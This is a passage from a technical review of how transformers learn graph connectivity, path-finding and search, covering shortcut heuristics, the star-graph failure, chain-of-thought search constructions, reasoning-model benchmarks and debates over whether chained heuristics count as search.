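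Two separate triangles show the difference. If each node counts as its own neighbor, two nodes in the same triangle share three neighbors, and two nodes in different triangles share none. Every node has degree 3, so the product of two nodes' degrees is 9 whether or not they are connected. Degrees are more useful in random graphs, where a node with many edges probably belongs to the largest connected piece, so two such nodes are probably connected.

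Ye and colleagues trained simplified networks with one, two or three layers, starting from random weights. The trained weights came close to this two-part form, although nothing in the training required it.

### How a single graph pushes the weights

Consider a one-layer network, which can reach three edges, and two training graphs that differ by one edge:

```
1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5
1 – 2 – 3       4 – 5
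```

In the first graph, nodes 1 and 5 are connected but four edges apart, so the algorithmic channel gives them a score of 0. Only the heuristic channel can raise that score, so this pair pushes *b* up. In the second graph, nodes 1 and 5 aren't connected, so a score of 0 is correct. Anything the heuristic channel adds is an error, so this pair pushes *b* down.

The loss function in the theory determines how strong these pushes are. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to "connected", then, apart from a constant and the channel's effect on the pair's score, they are:

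> push up from a connected pair = (1 − *p*) / *p*
>
> push down from an unconnected pair = 1

A connected pair pushes up with a strength of 9 when *p* is 10%, 1 when it is 50%, and only about 0.01 when it is 99%, while the push down from an unconnected pair is the same at every *p*. If the two graphs above were equally common and only nodes 1 and 5 mattered, the pushes would roughly balance at 50%. The network would have learned how often such pairs are connected, but not how to tell the two graphs apart.

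At the start of training, *p* is low for all connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network trained on 8-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the algorithmic channel gets the nearby pairs right, those pairs have little further effect on the weights. Training on unconnected pairs can then reduce *b* to zero, unless there are still enough distant pairs that only the heuristic channel can identify as connected.

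Ye and colleagues summarize this by saying that graphs within capacity favor the algorithm and graphs beyond it favor the heuristic. However, only disconnected graphs count against the heuristic. A connected graph never lowers *b*, however short its paths, because counting degrees can't connect the wrong nodes in it.

The theorem about graphs beyond capacity also covers only connected graphs, which are very rare in the 20-node training set. The average graph there has about 15 edges, and connecting 20 nodes takes at least 19. In a graph with several pieces, distant connected pairs still push *b* up, but unconnected pairs push it down. The theorem that *b* ends at zero assumes that the downward push is stronger, which is close to assuming the result. The argument makes the mechanism clear, but evidence that this mechanism decides the outcome in practice has to come from the experiments.

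### Training within capacity

The obvious test is to remove every training graph that contains a connected pair beyond the network's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer network, the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%. They then varied the longest distance allowed in training and tested the network on pairs of separate chains:

| Longest distance in training | Shorter chains | Longer chains |
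|---|---|---|
| 2 edges | Good | Poor |
| 3 edges (the network's capacity) | Good | Good |
| 4 edges | Poor | Poor |

So the network needs examples at the limit of its capacity and can tolerate only a few beyond it. When training sets mixed both kinds of graph, the network still got the two-chain graphs right as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

The same change worked for the standard two-layer transformer. When trained only on 20-node graphs with distances of up to nine edges, it generalized to the two chains of 10 nodes and did better on the two cliques. This is the most convincing result in the paper, since the architecture and the training method stayed the same. Filtering could have helped for another reason, such as making the graphs easier on average, but then a limit of two edges should have worked even better in the one-layer experiment.

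These results also suggest why adding layers didn't solve the problem. A three-layer network can handle pairs of nodes up to 27 edges apart, but no 20-node graph contains a pair that distant, so the training set has no examples at that limit. Filtering the data also requires knowing the network's capacity, which researchers have worked out for very few tasks.

### Three sets of search problems

Unlike determining connectivity, path-finding requires choosing a route. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* studies path-finding by comparing the six-layer network that learned from balanced graphs with two networks that differed from it only in their training graphs.

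The *naïve* set consists of ordinary random graphs. The generator adds one vertex at a time and draws edges to it from at most four randomly chosen earlier vertices, usually just one. It then picks a start and a goal at random. Most of these problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, so a rule that checks only the nearest edges solves them.

Longer lookaheads are rare because they require two long paths. For a lookahead of 6, the path to the goal and a separate path from the start must both be at least six edges long. Random edges make this unlikely because they create shorter routes and cause branches to rejoin. Saparov and colleagues found that the probability falls exponentially as the lookahead grows, and they call lookaheads above 6 "astronomically unlikely" in graphs of 41 vertices.

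The *star* set consists of star graphs in which both the number of branches and their length vary.

The *balanced* set covers all lookaheads evenly, with competing branches about as long as the path to the goal. This alone would leave clues, because the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge, and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, as well as extra vertices with several edges each. Finally, it renumbers all vertices at random, which prevents the kind of numbering bias that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the tree data.

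| Training set | Results on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Naïve | Poor at longer lookaheads, including some that occurred in training |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naïve ones |
| Balanced | Nearly perfect on all three sets |

The star-trained network did worse on naïve graphs, even though most of those need very little lookahead. In a star, no vertex has more than one incoming edge and only the start has more than one outgoing edge. Presumably the network had learned to rely on this, so training on long searches isn't enough if all the graphs have the same shape. Training on a balanced set doesn't guarantee success either, since most networks failed to learn from it once the graphs became large enough.

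### When training gives away the path

The star graph became well known because language models failed on it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to write out the whole path in graphs such as this one:

```
R → A → B → C → G    (goal)
R → X → Y → Z → W
```

Training used the normal method, *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each node of the path given the correct earlier nodes. To predict B, it is given "R A", so it only has to find the edge that starts at A and copy the node it leads to, as an induction head would. It can predict C and G in the same way, so it needs the goal only to choose A.

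Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. They argue that it removes the information the model needs to learn the first step. If the model had to find the path without seeing any of it, predicting C would take one lookup back from G, predicting B would take two, and predicting A would take three. Each prediction could build on the one before. When the model can see the correct path, it can get B and C right by copying forward, so training no longer rewards the shorter lookups from G. The model then has to learn the full chain of three lookups from its mistakes on A alone.

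In tests, two versions of GPT-2 and one non-transformer language model, Mamba, all chose the first node at random, even with only two branches of four edges each. When given the correct first node, they got the remaining nodes right. With two branches, they therefore got the whole path right half the time.

The models never learned the first step, which is different from the familiar problem of small errors adding up, where a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has an 86% chance of making a mistake somewhere in 200 tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists another difficulty, that a model in normal use has to continue from its own earlier choices, which may be wrong. This difficulty explains why a model that picks X goes on to write Y, Z and W, but not why it picks X.

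### Attempts to fix the star-graph failure

Writing the path backward, from the goal to the start, makes the task easy because the model can then find each node with a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct path with blank tokens during training, so that the model had to predict all the nodes at once. This worked in 5 of 15 experiments by the count of Frydenlund (2024) in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, although the paper names only four of the successes. None had more than four branches.

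Frydenlund looked for other causes by changing one part of the task at a time. The models had six layers and trained on 2 million graphs with branches of four edges. The table shows how many of 11 runs reached at least 95% accuracy on whole answers.

| Version of the task | 2 branches | 3 branches | 4 branches | 5 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled edges (the original task) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
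| Shuffled edges, only the first node to predict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled edges, path written backward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled edges, goal named before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Edges of each branch kept in order | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, with a second goal for each training graph | 100% | 91% | 91% | 36% |
| Edges of each branch kept in order, goal named before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

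The second row matters for Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation because the model still fails when it has to predict only A and has nothing to copy. So the easy steps don't simply crowd out the hard one. The result fits the idea that the model lacks intermediate steps to build on, since predicting only A doesn't supply them either. It also means that removing the cheat is not enough to fix the failure.

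Listing the edges of a branch in order helps a great deal. If R→A, A→B, B→C and C→G appear in that order, each position can pass A to the next until A reaches G's position. In a shuffled list, the edge a position needs may come later, and the causal mask prevents the position from attending to it.

Training on the same graph with a second goal, which Frydenlund calls a *structured sample*, prevents the model from memorizing one answer per graph. When the edges were shuffled and the graphs had at least three branches, structured samples stopped the models from overfitting, but the models still failed the task.

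Removing the causal mask is another remedy. Frydenlund found settings in which an encoder-only model, where every position can attend to every other, consistently solved the task. The networks of Saparov and colleagues also had no causal mask, and they learned star graphs with shuffled edges. But they trained on more than 400 times as many examples, with branches of many lengths, so the lack of a mask may not be the only reason they succeeded.

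Predicting two tokens at a time keeps the forward order but forces the model to predict B before it sees A. A two-layer network trained this way on a small star developed a backward circuit that it otherwise lacked. This supports the argument about lost information, since predicting B this way restores one of the missing steps. But the methods in Frydenlund's 2025 study stopped working on larger stars, so none of these remedies is a general solution.

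### Grids and separate chains

When a network has to memorize a single graph, the graph's shape also matters. Roy and Saparov attribute their networks' success on grids to the nodes' coordinates. In a grid, a path leads from *u* to *v* exactly when none of *v*'s coordinates is smaller than the matching coordinate of *u*. They argue that separate chains are harder because their nodes lack such coordinates. This is true if each node has only one number. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, whichever of A and D had the larger number would wrongly seem reachable from the other.

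But two numbers are enough:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | (3, 6) | (4, 1) | (5, 2) | (6, 3) |

Both numbers rise along each chain, and moving from one chain to the other always lowers one of the numbers. The same arrangement works for any number of chains, so a lack of suitable coordinates can't explain the difference.

Roy and Saparov explain the greater ease of longer chains by the number of connected pairs to learn from, which may also explain the advantage of grids. A square grid of 100 nodes has 2,925 ordered pairs connected by a path, while ten chains of 10 nodes have only 450. The networks also reached close to 100% accuracy on both five and ten chains of 20 nodes. Chain length therefore seems to matter more than the number of chains, and transformers can learn separate chains in at least some cases.

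Grids also become harder as they gain dimensions. With 100 nodes, accuracy was much lower on a five-dimensional grid than on a one-dimensional one. Widening the network hardly helped, but increasing the number of nodes to 400 did.

Coordinates are also an unusual shortcut because they give the right answer for every pair of nodes in the graph, including pairs absent from training, but are useless on any other graph. Whether a network that uses them counts as having generalized depends on whether the test uses new pairs from the same graph or a new graph.

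### What makes a training set favorable

In these experiments, models kept shortcuts that rarely failed on the training data. Random graphs seldom consist of two long chains, and naïve search problems seldom need more than two steps of lookahead. Simple rules fail often on the balanced set, by contrast.

But exposing the shortcut is enough only if the model can also learn the general procedure. On the star graph, guessing the first node fails in at least half the examples, and the models kept guessing. Ye and colleagues' networks can learn the procedure only if the paths are short enough for the number of layers. On the star graph, learning it seems to require that partial progress improve the model's predictions. Finding C from G doesn't help a model that is trained only to choose A, or one that can already get C by copying.

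Mixing easy and hard problems may provide that partial progress. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on trees with shuffled edges, using a causal mask and teacher forcing, and it still learned to climb from the goal. The trees contained paths of many lengths, so climbing one or two edges was enough for some of them. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' network failed on star graphs when it trained only on branches of four edges. Yao and colleagues also needed much less data for multi-hop facts when they introduced longer questions in stages. These studies differ in many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

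### How ordinary text compares

Ordinary text probably resembles the naïve set in that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. It also reveals the path during training. An author may plan the end of a story before writing the beginning, but the model sees all the earlier sentences whenever it predicts the next word. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that story-writing has the same problem as the star graph. Ordinary text also isn't filtered to suit a particular model's capacity.

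In other respects, text is more favorable to learning a general procedure. People usually present connected steps in a sensible order, as in Frydenlund's easier versions of the task, and they often state the question first. The same facts appear in answers to many different questions, like a graph with several goals. Text also contains problems of many lengths. Large language models have far more layers than the networks in these experiments, so fewer of these problems exceed their capacity.

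This mixture should teach models to combine a few lookups more reliably than many. Language models' accuracy drops steeply between two-hop and four-hop questions, which is consistent with this, but having too few layers would cause a similar drop. Direct evidence would require real data, and all the training sets compared here are synthetic. Roy and Saparov leave open whether pretrained language models have learned usable coordinates for real graphs, such as networks of causes and effects.

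## What writing the steps out adds

In a chain of thought, the number of layers limits only how much a model can do between one written token and the next.

How much writing the steps out helps depends on what the model writes. If it writes only the path from R to G in the example tree, its first token is still A or X, and choosing between them is as hard as before. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* argues that with chain of thought in general, a model can in the worst case avoid a wrong turn only by searching inside a forward pass. Written steps make path-finding easier if the model can start with something simpler than the answer, or if it can backtrack after a mistake.

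### Back to the root, then forward

In a tree, it is simpler to start with the path from the goal to the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to write this path and then reverse it. From G, it would write F, E, D, C, B, A and R, then A, B, C, D, E, F and G. This takes 14 steps instead of 7, but none requires looking ahead.

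Each edge enters the network as one vector with a slot for the parent and a slot for the child. At each step, the network finds the edge whose child slot matches the current node and copies it, much as a deduction head would. The parent in that edge is the next node to look up.

One attention head is enough for the backward path. The full task takes two, because one head must detect when the path has reached the root and switch the other from climbing to descending. At R, the edge list includes both A and X as possible next steps, but only A is in the path the network has just written.

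This result depends on an input that gives each edge as a single vector, so the network doesn't need the copying step that took up the whole first layer in the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues. For the backward task, training also adjusts only one matrix, which controls which nodes match.

### Depth-first search with two layers

In a general directed graph, going backward can lead to dead ends too. Ma and Sojoudi study a model that writes out a depth-first search instead, including every backtracking step. They prove that a single layer needs far more capacity for this than two layers do.

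Their prompts list the source and target of each edge at separate positions. A single layer can't first pair them up and then look up the edge it needs. On a dense graph with *N* nodes, its heads would have to deliver a number of bits proportional to *N*<sup>2</sup> to the last position. With two layers, *N* log *N* is enough. (This is a statement about the width of a layer. The researchers claim no saving in parameters or running time.)

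In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies each node onto the position after it. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head raises the score of every child of the current node, then cancels the score of any node already in the written trace.
- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current node. Trips to a child and back cancel out, which leaves only the node from which the search first arrived.

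The forward score is higher, so the network goes back only when there is nowhere new to go. Suppose it has chosen X at the start, and the two scores are 2 and 1:

| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| R X Y | Z: 2 | X: 1 | Z |
| R X Y Z | – | Y: 1 | Y |
| R X Y Z Y | – | X: 1 | X |
| R X Y Z Y X | – | R: 1 | R |
| R X Y Z Y X R | A: 2 | – | A |

The network reaches G after 13 moves, compared with 7 if it had chosen A first. It uses the goal only to detect when to stop, not to choose its moves. With more layers, it could look ahead and avoid some detours.

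Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the second layer's attention weights. All the training examples are renumbered copies of one small graph, in which a short chain leads to a node with several leaves. The goal is unreachable, so the network trains only on visiting each leaf and coming back. In an experiment with 16 nodes, this training was enough for the network to choose valid moves on random graphs with cycles. Nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from took about 500 times as much training as the rest.

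The proof leaves a lot out, however. The first layer is fixed in advance, and the second starts from specially chosen weights. If all of the second layer's trainable weights start out equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

### Learning to search from rewards

Those training examples contain complete search traces. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team that studied the one-layer network, trains a transformer without them. The transformer moves through a hidden tree and observes only whether its current node is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

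The network again learns two complementary heads. One identifies the moves already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it elsewhere. When the network has tried every child, all the downward moves have such low scores that going up scores highest.

Training begins with trees one level deep. The network learns to leave a wrong leaf, but it doesn't yet reliably go back up from an inner node whose children have all failed. So if each node has three children, the network's success rate falls roughly threefold with each additional level. Further training on trees two levels deep fixes this, and Yang and colleagues prove that the network then also succeeds on deeper trees, up to a depth set in advance.

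Under the task's rules, an episode ends if the network repeats a move at the same node, so once it leaves a branch it can't return. Any strategy that always finds the goal must then finish each branch before leaving it, which is depth-first search. The result shows that a transformer can learn depth-first search from a sparse reward, but not that it would still do so if the rules allowed other methods.

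### Small networks trained on written searches

Saparov and colleagues tested how well ordinary training works when a network can write out its search. In one test, the network received a graph and part of a depth-first trace, and had to predict the next vertex. The training examples covered short and long backtracks evenly. Three-layer networks learned the task at every graph size tested, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

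Another test used *selection-inference*, which splits each step of the search in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that has an unvisited child, then names such a child. Repeating these two steps enough times always finds the goal. The researchers used a four-layer network and evenly varied the number of vertices to choose from and the number of children. Larger graphs again made learning harder.

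Making the networks bigger didn't help on graphs of up to 35 vertices in the first test or 45 in the second. With depth-first traces, larger networks did learn from fewer examples, but each example required so much more computation that the advantage disappeared. Larger networks could still be useful when training data is scarcer than computing power, so "scale does not help" slightly overstates the result of this test.

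These results don't contradict Ma and Sojoudi's proof. Their network starts with a working first layer and trains on one carefully chosen graph, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained every layer on many different graphs. This difference suggests that learning to find the right edges may be harder than learning the rule for choosing a move.

### Several branches in one vector

When a model writes a token, it has to choose one node, even if several look equally good. *Continuous chain of thought* removes this restriction by feeding the vector computed at the last position back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. Hao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 under the name Coconut.

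Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a vector can hold many nodes at once. In their construction, with *m* the number of nodes reachable from the start in at most *c* steps, it has this form:

> thought after *c* steps = (1/√*m*) × sum of the vectors of those *m* nodes

In the example tree, the first thought combines R, A and X. The second adds B and Y, the third adds C and Z, and the seventh adds G. The network has two layers. The first stores each edge in one place. In the second, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds those edges' targets. An MLP then removes weak traces of other nodes and makes the remaining nodes equally strong.

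This looks a lot like path merging inside a forward pass, but it keeps a single set that grows by one edge per step, while path merging keeps a set at every vertex, and each of those sets can double in each layer. The single set also doesn't record which branch a node came from. After seven steps it shows that G is reachable from R, but not whether to go to A or X. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only which of two candidate nodes is reachable.

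The continuous method needs at most as many steps as the longest distance in the graph. For written steps in a network of fixed depth, the best known result was a number of steps proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> for a graph of *n* nodes, though this was not a proven minimum. Ma and Sojoudi's construction does better because depth-first search enters each node once and backs out of it at most once, making at most 2(*n* − 1) moves in total. The continuous method still has the advantage, but a much smaller one.

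### Do trained models keep several branches open?

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with continuous thoughts on problems that take three or four steps, and it got nearly all of them right. The same network with a written chain of thought got about 75%, and a 12-layer one got 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

They also measured how much each thought attended to different edges. The groups in this table overlap because edges on the correct path are also frontier edges, and frontier edges are also reachable.

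| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| On the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 2.23 |

At first the network follows all branches, as in the theory. By step 4 it attends most to the correct one, so it isn't simply running breadth-first search. The researchers suspected that training on correct paths caused this preference, but a similar one developed when they used random frontier nodes as the intermediate targets instead. They don't explain why. The network may also be working backward from the candidates. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares continuous thoughts with both forward frontiers and the candidates' ancestors, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

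*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training keeps several branches open. In a simplified two-layer model, the strength of a thought's match to particular edges stays bounded during training, so the model never fully commits to one branch.

In language models, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds signs of several candidates in one vector only when the model was trained from scratch on continuous thoughts. Fine-tuned models learned shortcuts instead. Models used without such training tended to settle on a single token, as ordinary pretraining had trained them to do. So far, parallel search in continuous thoughts has been found only in small, specially trained networks.

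### Reasoning models on long paths

*Reasoning models* are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang, Saparov and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on graph problems.

On an existing benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini found 99% of paths and DeepSeek's R1 found 96%, compared with 75–79% for two ordinary language models. But the average lookahead in that benchmark is below 2, so the researchers generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start. Accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches, and then fell to zero. The larger o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths in graphs with two branches and none in graphs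 with more.

The models rarely ran out of tokens, and they wrote less on the hardest problems. They also failed on long chains without branches, but all of them were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the edges in order. This suggests that they had trouble finding the next edge in a long, shuffled list, rather than choosing between branches.

R1's written reasoning supports this. In 20 cases where it wrongly concluded there was no path, it had overlooked an edge partway along in 15 and a whole branch at the start in 5. It usually continued correctly from there, but on the wrong branch. In 20 cases where it gave a wrong path, it had invented an edge in 16.

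Over such long paths, even rare mistakes like these add up. Backtracking doesn't help if the model has wrongly ruled out the correct branch, because nothing prompts it to try that branch again.

The same graphs were harder when written as proofs in ordinary language, with edges such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal." The reasoning models only had to name the next step, but their accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of around 16 to 32. It settled near chance, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

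Smaller models reach their limits earlier. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with a thinking mode, solved 87% of problems on graphs of 31–50 nodes in at least one of several attempts, and 58% on graphs of 51–80 nodes. Without thinking, it solved 37% on the smaller graphs and 28% on the larger ones.

Thinking at length also does not guarantee a good search. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models explore hidden trees and gave them a rough estimate of how promising each visited node was. Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking unvisited nodes at random, and its thinking mode did worse. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good searches improved its results.

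### Newer models and the 2024 prediction

Larger, newer models do better on at least some problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro found optimal plans for problems so complex that classical search programs failed on them. The study attributes this to the models using written thoughts as working memory and breaking a huge search into a series of manageable lookups. If so, the models succeeded partly by finding structure that made most of the search unnecessary. A shuffled graph with meaningless names has less of this structure.

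In 2024, Saparov and colleagues predicted that standard training would not be enough for path-finding. Reasoning models can't settle the prediction as worded, because they are trained with reinforcement learning, which is arguably a different kind of training. But the prediction now looks too pessimistic about what transformers can do, since R1 and o3-mini find complete paths at lookaheads well above 20, the longest on which Saparov and colleagues trained their small networks.

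The doubt about *robust* search has held up better, at least for the models of 2025. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested nothing newer than o3, so their results don't show where the models of late 2026 fail, or whether they still fail so abruptly. A model that can run code doesn't need to search a graph itself, since a short breadth-first search program would solve every graph in their test. It's harder to use code for a proof in ordinary language, because the model first has to translate every fact into a graph.

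## Whether chained heuristics count as search

A model that writes out a depth-first search, including the dead ends, is clearly searching. It's less clear whether a network that picks A at R in a single forward pass is searching. Researchers who agree on what the network computes can still disagree about this, because they define search differently.

### Two definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training produces a network that itself optimizes for something. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly.

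This definition concerns the system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer looked through options. Similarly, a network that classifies images usually isn't an optimizer, even though training optimized it. Hubinger and colleagues contrast optimizers with networks of highly tuned heuristics, and they rule out any model that learns a separate answer for every input. They also admit that no general, precise definition of an optimizer exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. *Searching for Search* raises the same problem about the word "search", since the possible search algorithms seem far more varied than the usual examples.

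John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, instead defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to list complete plans and score each one. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and use the same procedure for each part. This works only if the procedure accepts different start and end points, which Wentworth calls being *retargetable*. In his view, we evaluate a plan's consequences to tell whether the search worked, but the search process need not evaluate them itself.

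A system can count as search under one definition but not the other. A table that stores a route between every pair of nodes in one graph gives a route to any goal in that graph without comparing anything. Hubinger and colleagues' definition therefore excludes it. Wentworth's excludes it only if a single graph is too narrow a range of problems.

### Five tests

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to represent alternatives, score them against a goal, and choose based on the scores. Wentworth's definition requires the procedure to accept different goals as input and to transfer to other problems. The table applies these five tests to the mechanisms found in transformers.

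| Mechanism | Represents alternatives | Scores them against the goal | Score decides | Goal is a variable | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Subgoal chains | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Reachable sets | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Two-hop recall | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Arithmetic votes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

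Computer scientists would call backward chaining a backward search, despite its limits. In a tree, only one edge leads into each node, so the network has no alternatives to score as it climbs from the goal. The network copies the goal from the prompt, so the goal can vary. The climb works on new trees, but not when the path needs more layers than the network has, and it would need changes to handle graphs in which several edges lead into a node.

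**Subgoal chains** in the registers are pieces of path from different branches, including wrong ones. But the network picks their starting nodes mostly by node number, not because they are options for the next step. It evaluates a chain only by whether it shares a node with the climb from the goal, which can decide the answer on long paths. The goal is still a variable because it determines where that climb starts. Transfer is limited in the same way as for the climb, and also depends on where the chains happen to start.

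A and X each have a reachable set, and each gets a score of yes or no depending on whether its set contains G, the goal given in the prompt. This score probably decides the answer, but the same merges of sets also appeared in many inputs that the networks got wrong. The method transfers to new graphs of several shapes, but only to lookaheads slightly beyond those used in training.

Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead construction makes the scoring explicit. One attention head marks the children from which the goal is within range, another marks all children of the current node, and a third counts earlier visits.

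Two-hop recall involves no choice between alternatives. For example, Dallas is in one state, and that state has one capital. The question can ask for the governor instead of the capital, but this changes which lookup to do, not which destination to reach, so the goal is only partly a variable. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' network, recall transferred to new combinations of facts, but not to facts that training had never used as the second hop.

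When the model does arithmetic, it scores every possible answer and picks the highest, but it doesn't seem to check candidates against a goal, for example by adding 68 to 158 to see whether the result is 226. Without a goal, scoring options and picking the highest is weak evidence of search, since an image classifier does the same. The operator affects which of the model's rules apply, but it isn't a goal. Many of the rules cover only particular ranges of numbers or a single operation, so they don't transfer to other kinds of problem.

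*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of search, in a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets and prunes those that hit obstacles, and the strongest path suppresses competing paths.

### Search or dynamic programming?

Reachable sets come closest to passing all the tests, but they also look like *dynamic programming*, a method that solves overlapping subproblems once and stores the results for reuse. Ideally, the sets grow like this:

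> vertices within 2*m* steps of *v* = all vertices within *m* steps of any vertex that is itself within *m* steps of *v*

The goal doesn't appear in this rule. If the goal were Z instead of G, the algorithm would build the same sets, and only the final comparison between A and X would change.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* nevertheless describes the whole process as search, done at every vertex in parallel. Wentworth's account partly supports this, because he counts storing solutions to common subproblems as a general way to speed up search. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, using the sets to choose between A and X is search, even with only two options, but building the sets isn't, because nothing is scored.

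So the algorithm does both, but most of its computation is dynamic programming. On an ordinary computer this would be wasteful for a single question, since a search from R needs only one set of visited nodes, not one for each of the eleven nodes. In a transformer, the extra sets don't require any more layers.

### Every search program consists of small steps

Finding local heuristics in a network doesn't rule out search, because any search program consists of simple local operations. When a computer runs breadth-first search, its processor copies numbers, compares them and jumps to other instructions, and none of these operations is a search by itself. Someone who saw only the operations would find a long series of small checks, and if the checks ran in parallel, even their order would reveal little about the program.

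Kim and colleagues prove that the parts of a transformer can also perform search together. They construct weights that let a transformer carry out several search strategies one step at a time. The input is a record of the search so far. After *T* steps with at most *B* new states each, it contains at most *TB* + 1 states, including the root. The transformer's output exactly matches the strategy's probabilities for choosing each state next. The number of layers stays fixed, while the size of the vectors grows with *T* and *B*. They chose these weights by hand rather than finding them by training.

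If everything consists of small steps, we need another way to tell an algorithm from a collection of rules, and circuit theory suggests one. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers requires a different circuit. Theorists call a family of circuits *uniform* if a single program can generate the circuit for every size. Without this requirement, each circuit could have its answers built in.

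By analogy, a set of local rules is more like an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. "Find the edge that leads into this node and copy its source" describes every deduction head in the tree network, and would also describe those in a deeper network. No comparably short description is known for the arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B, some of which promote sets of unrelated numbers. But this standard doesn't distinguish search from other algorithms, since a uniform circuit for addition meets it without searching.

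### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post, proposes heuristics as the basic unit for understanding neural networks. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a Boolean operation. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. This account is broader than the bag of heuristics in arithmetic, where most rules contribute to the answer in parallel, because it also covers rules that work in sequence, such as deduction heads.

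The post's first claim is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks generalize by combining heuristics in new ways. Its second claim, which the author is less sure of, is that learning and combining enough heuristics could lead to artificial general intelligence. Both claims are compatible with language models searching or planning. The author expects heuristics to carry out the search, and takes the same view of the debate over whether the chess network Leela looks several moves ahead or has learned patterns that span several moves.

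The hypothesis is hard to refute because, as the author admits, a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce practically any computation, so it fits every prediction about future systems. A more testable version is that people can understand the heuristics and that the heuristics reproduce what the network does. The author guesses that a forward pass might take between a thousand and a million heuristics. The evidence so far may also be biased, because simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complex data structures.

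### OthelloGPT's rules

One example the post cites is OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move in the board game Othello. In a legal move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change color.

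OthelloGPT receives only the list of moves, but it represents the whole board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes classified squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy. Changing this representation also changed the predicted moves.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that OthelloGPT updates the board with many separate rules rather than one compact procedure. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

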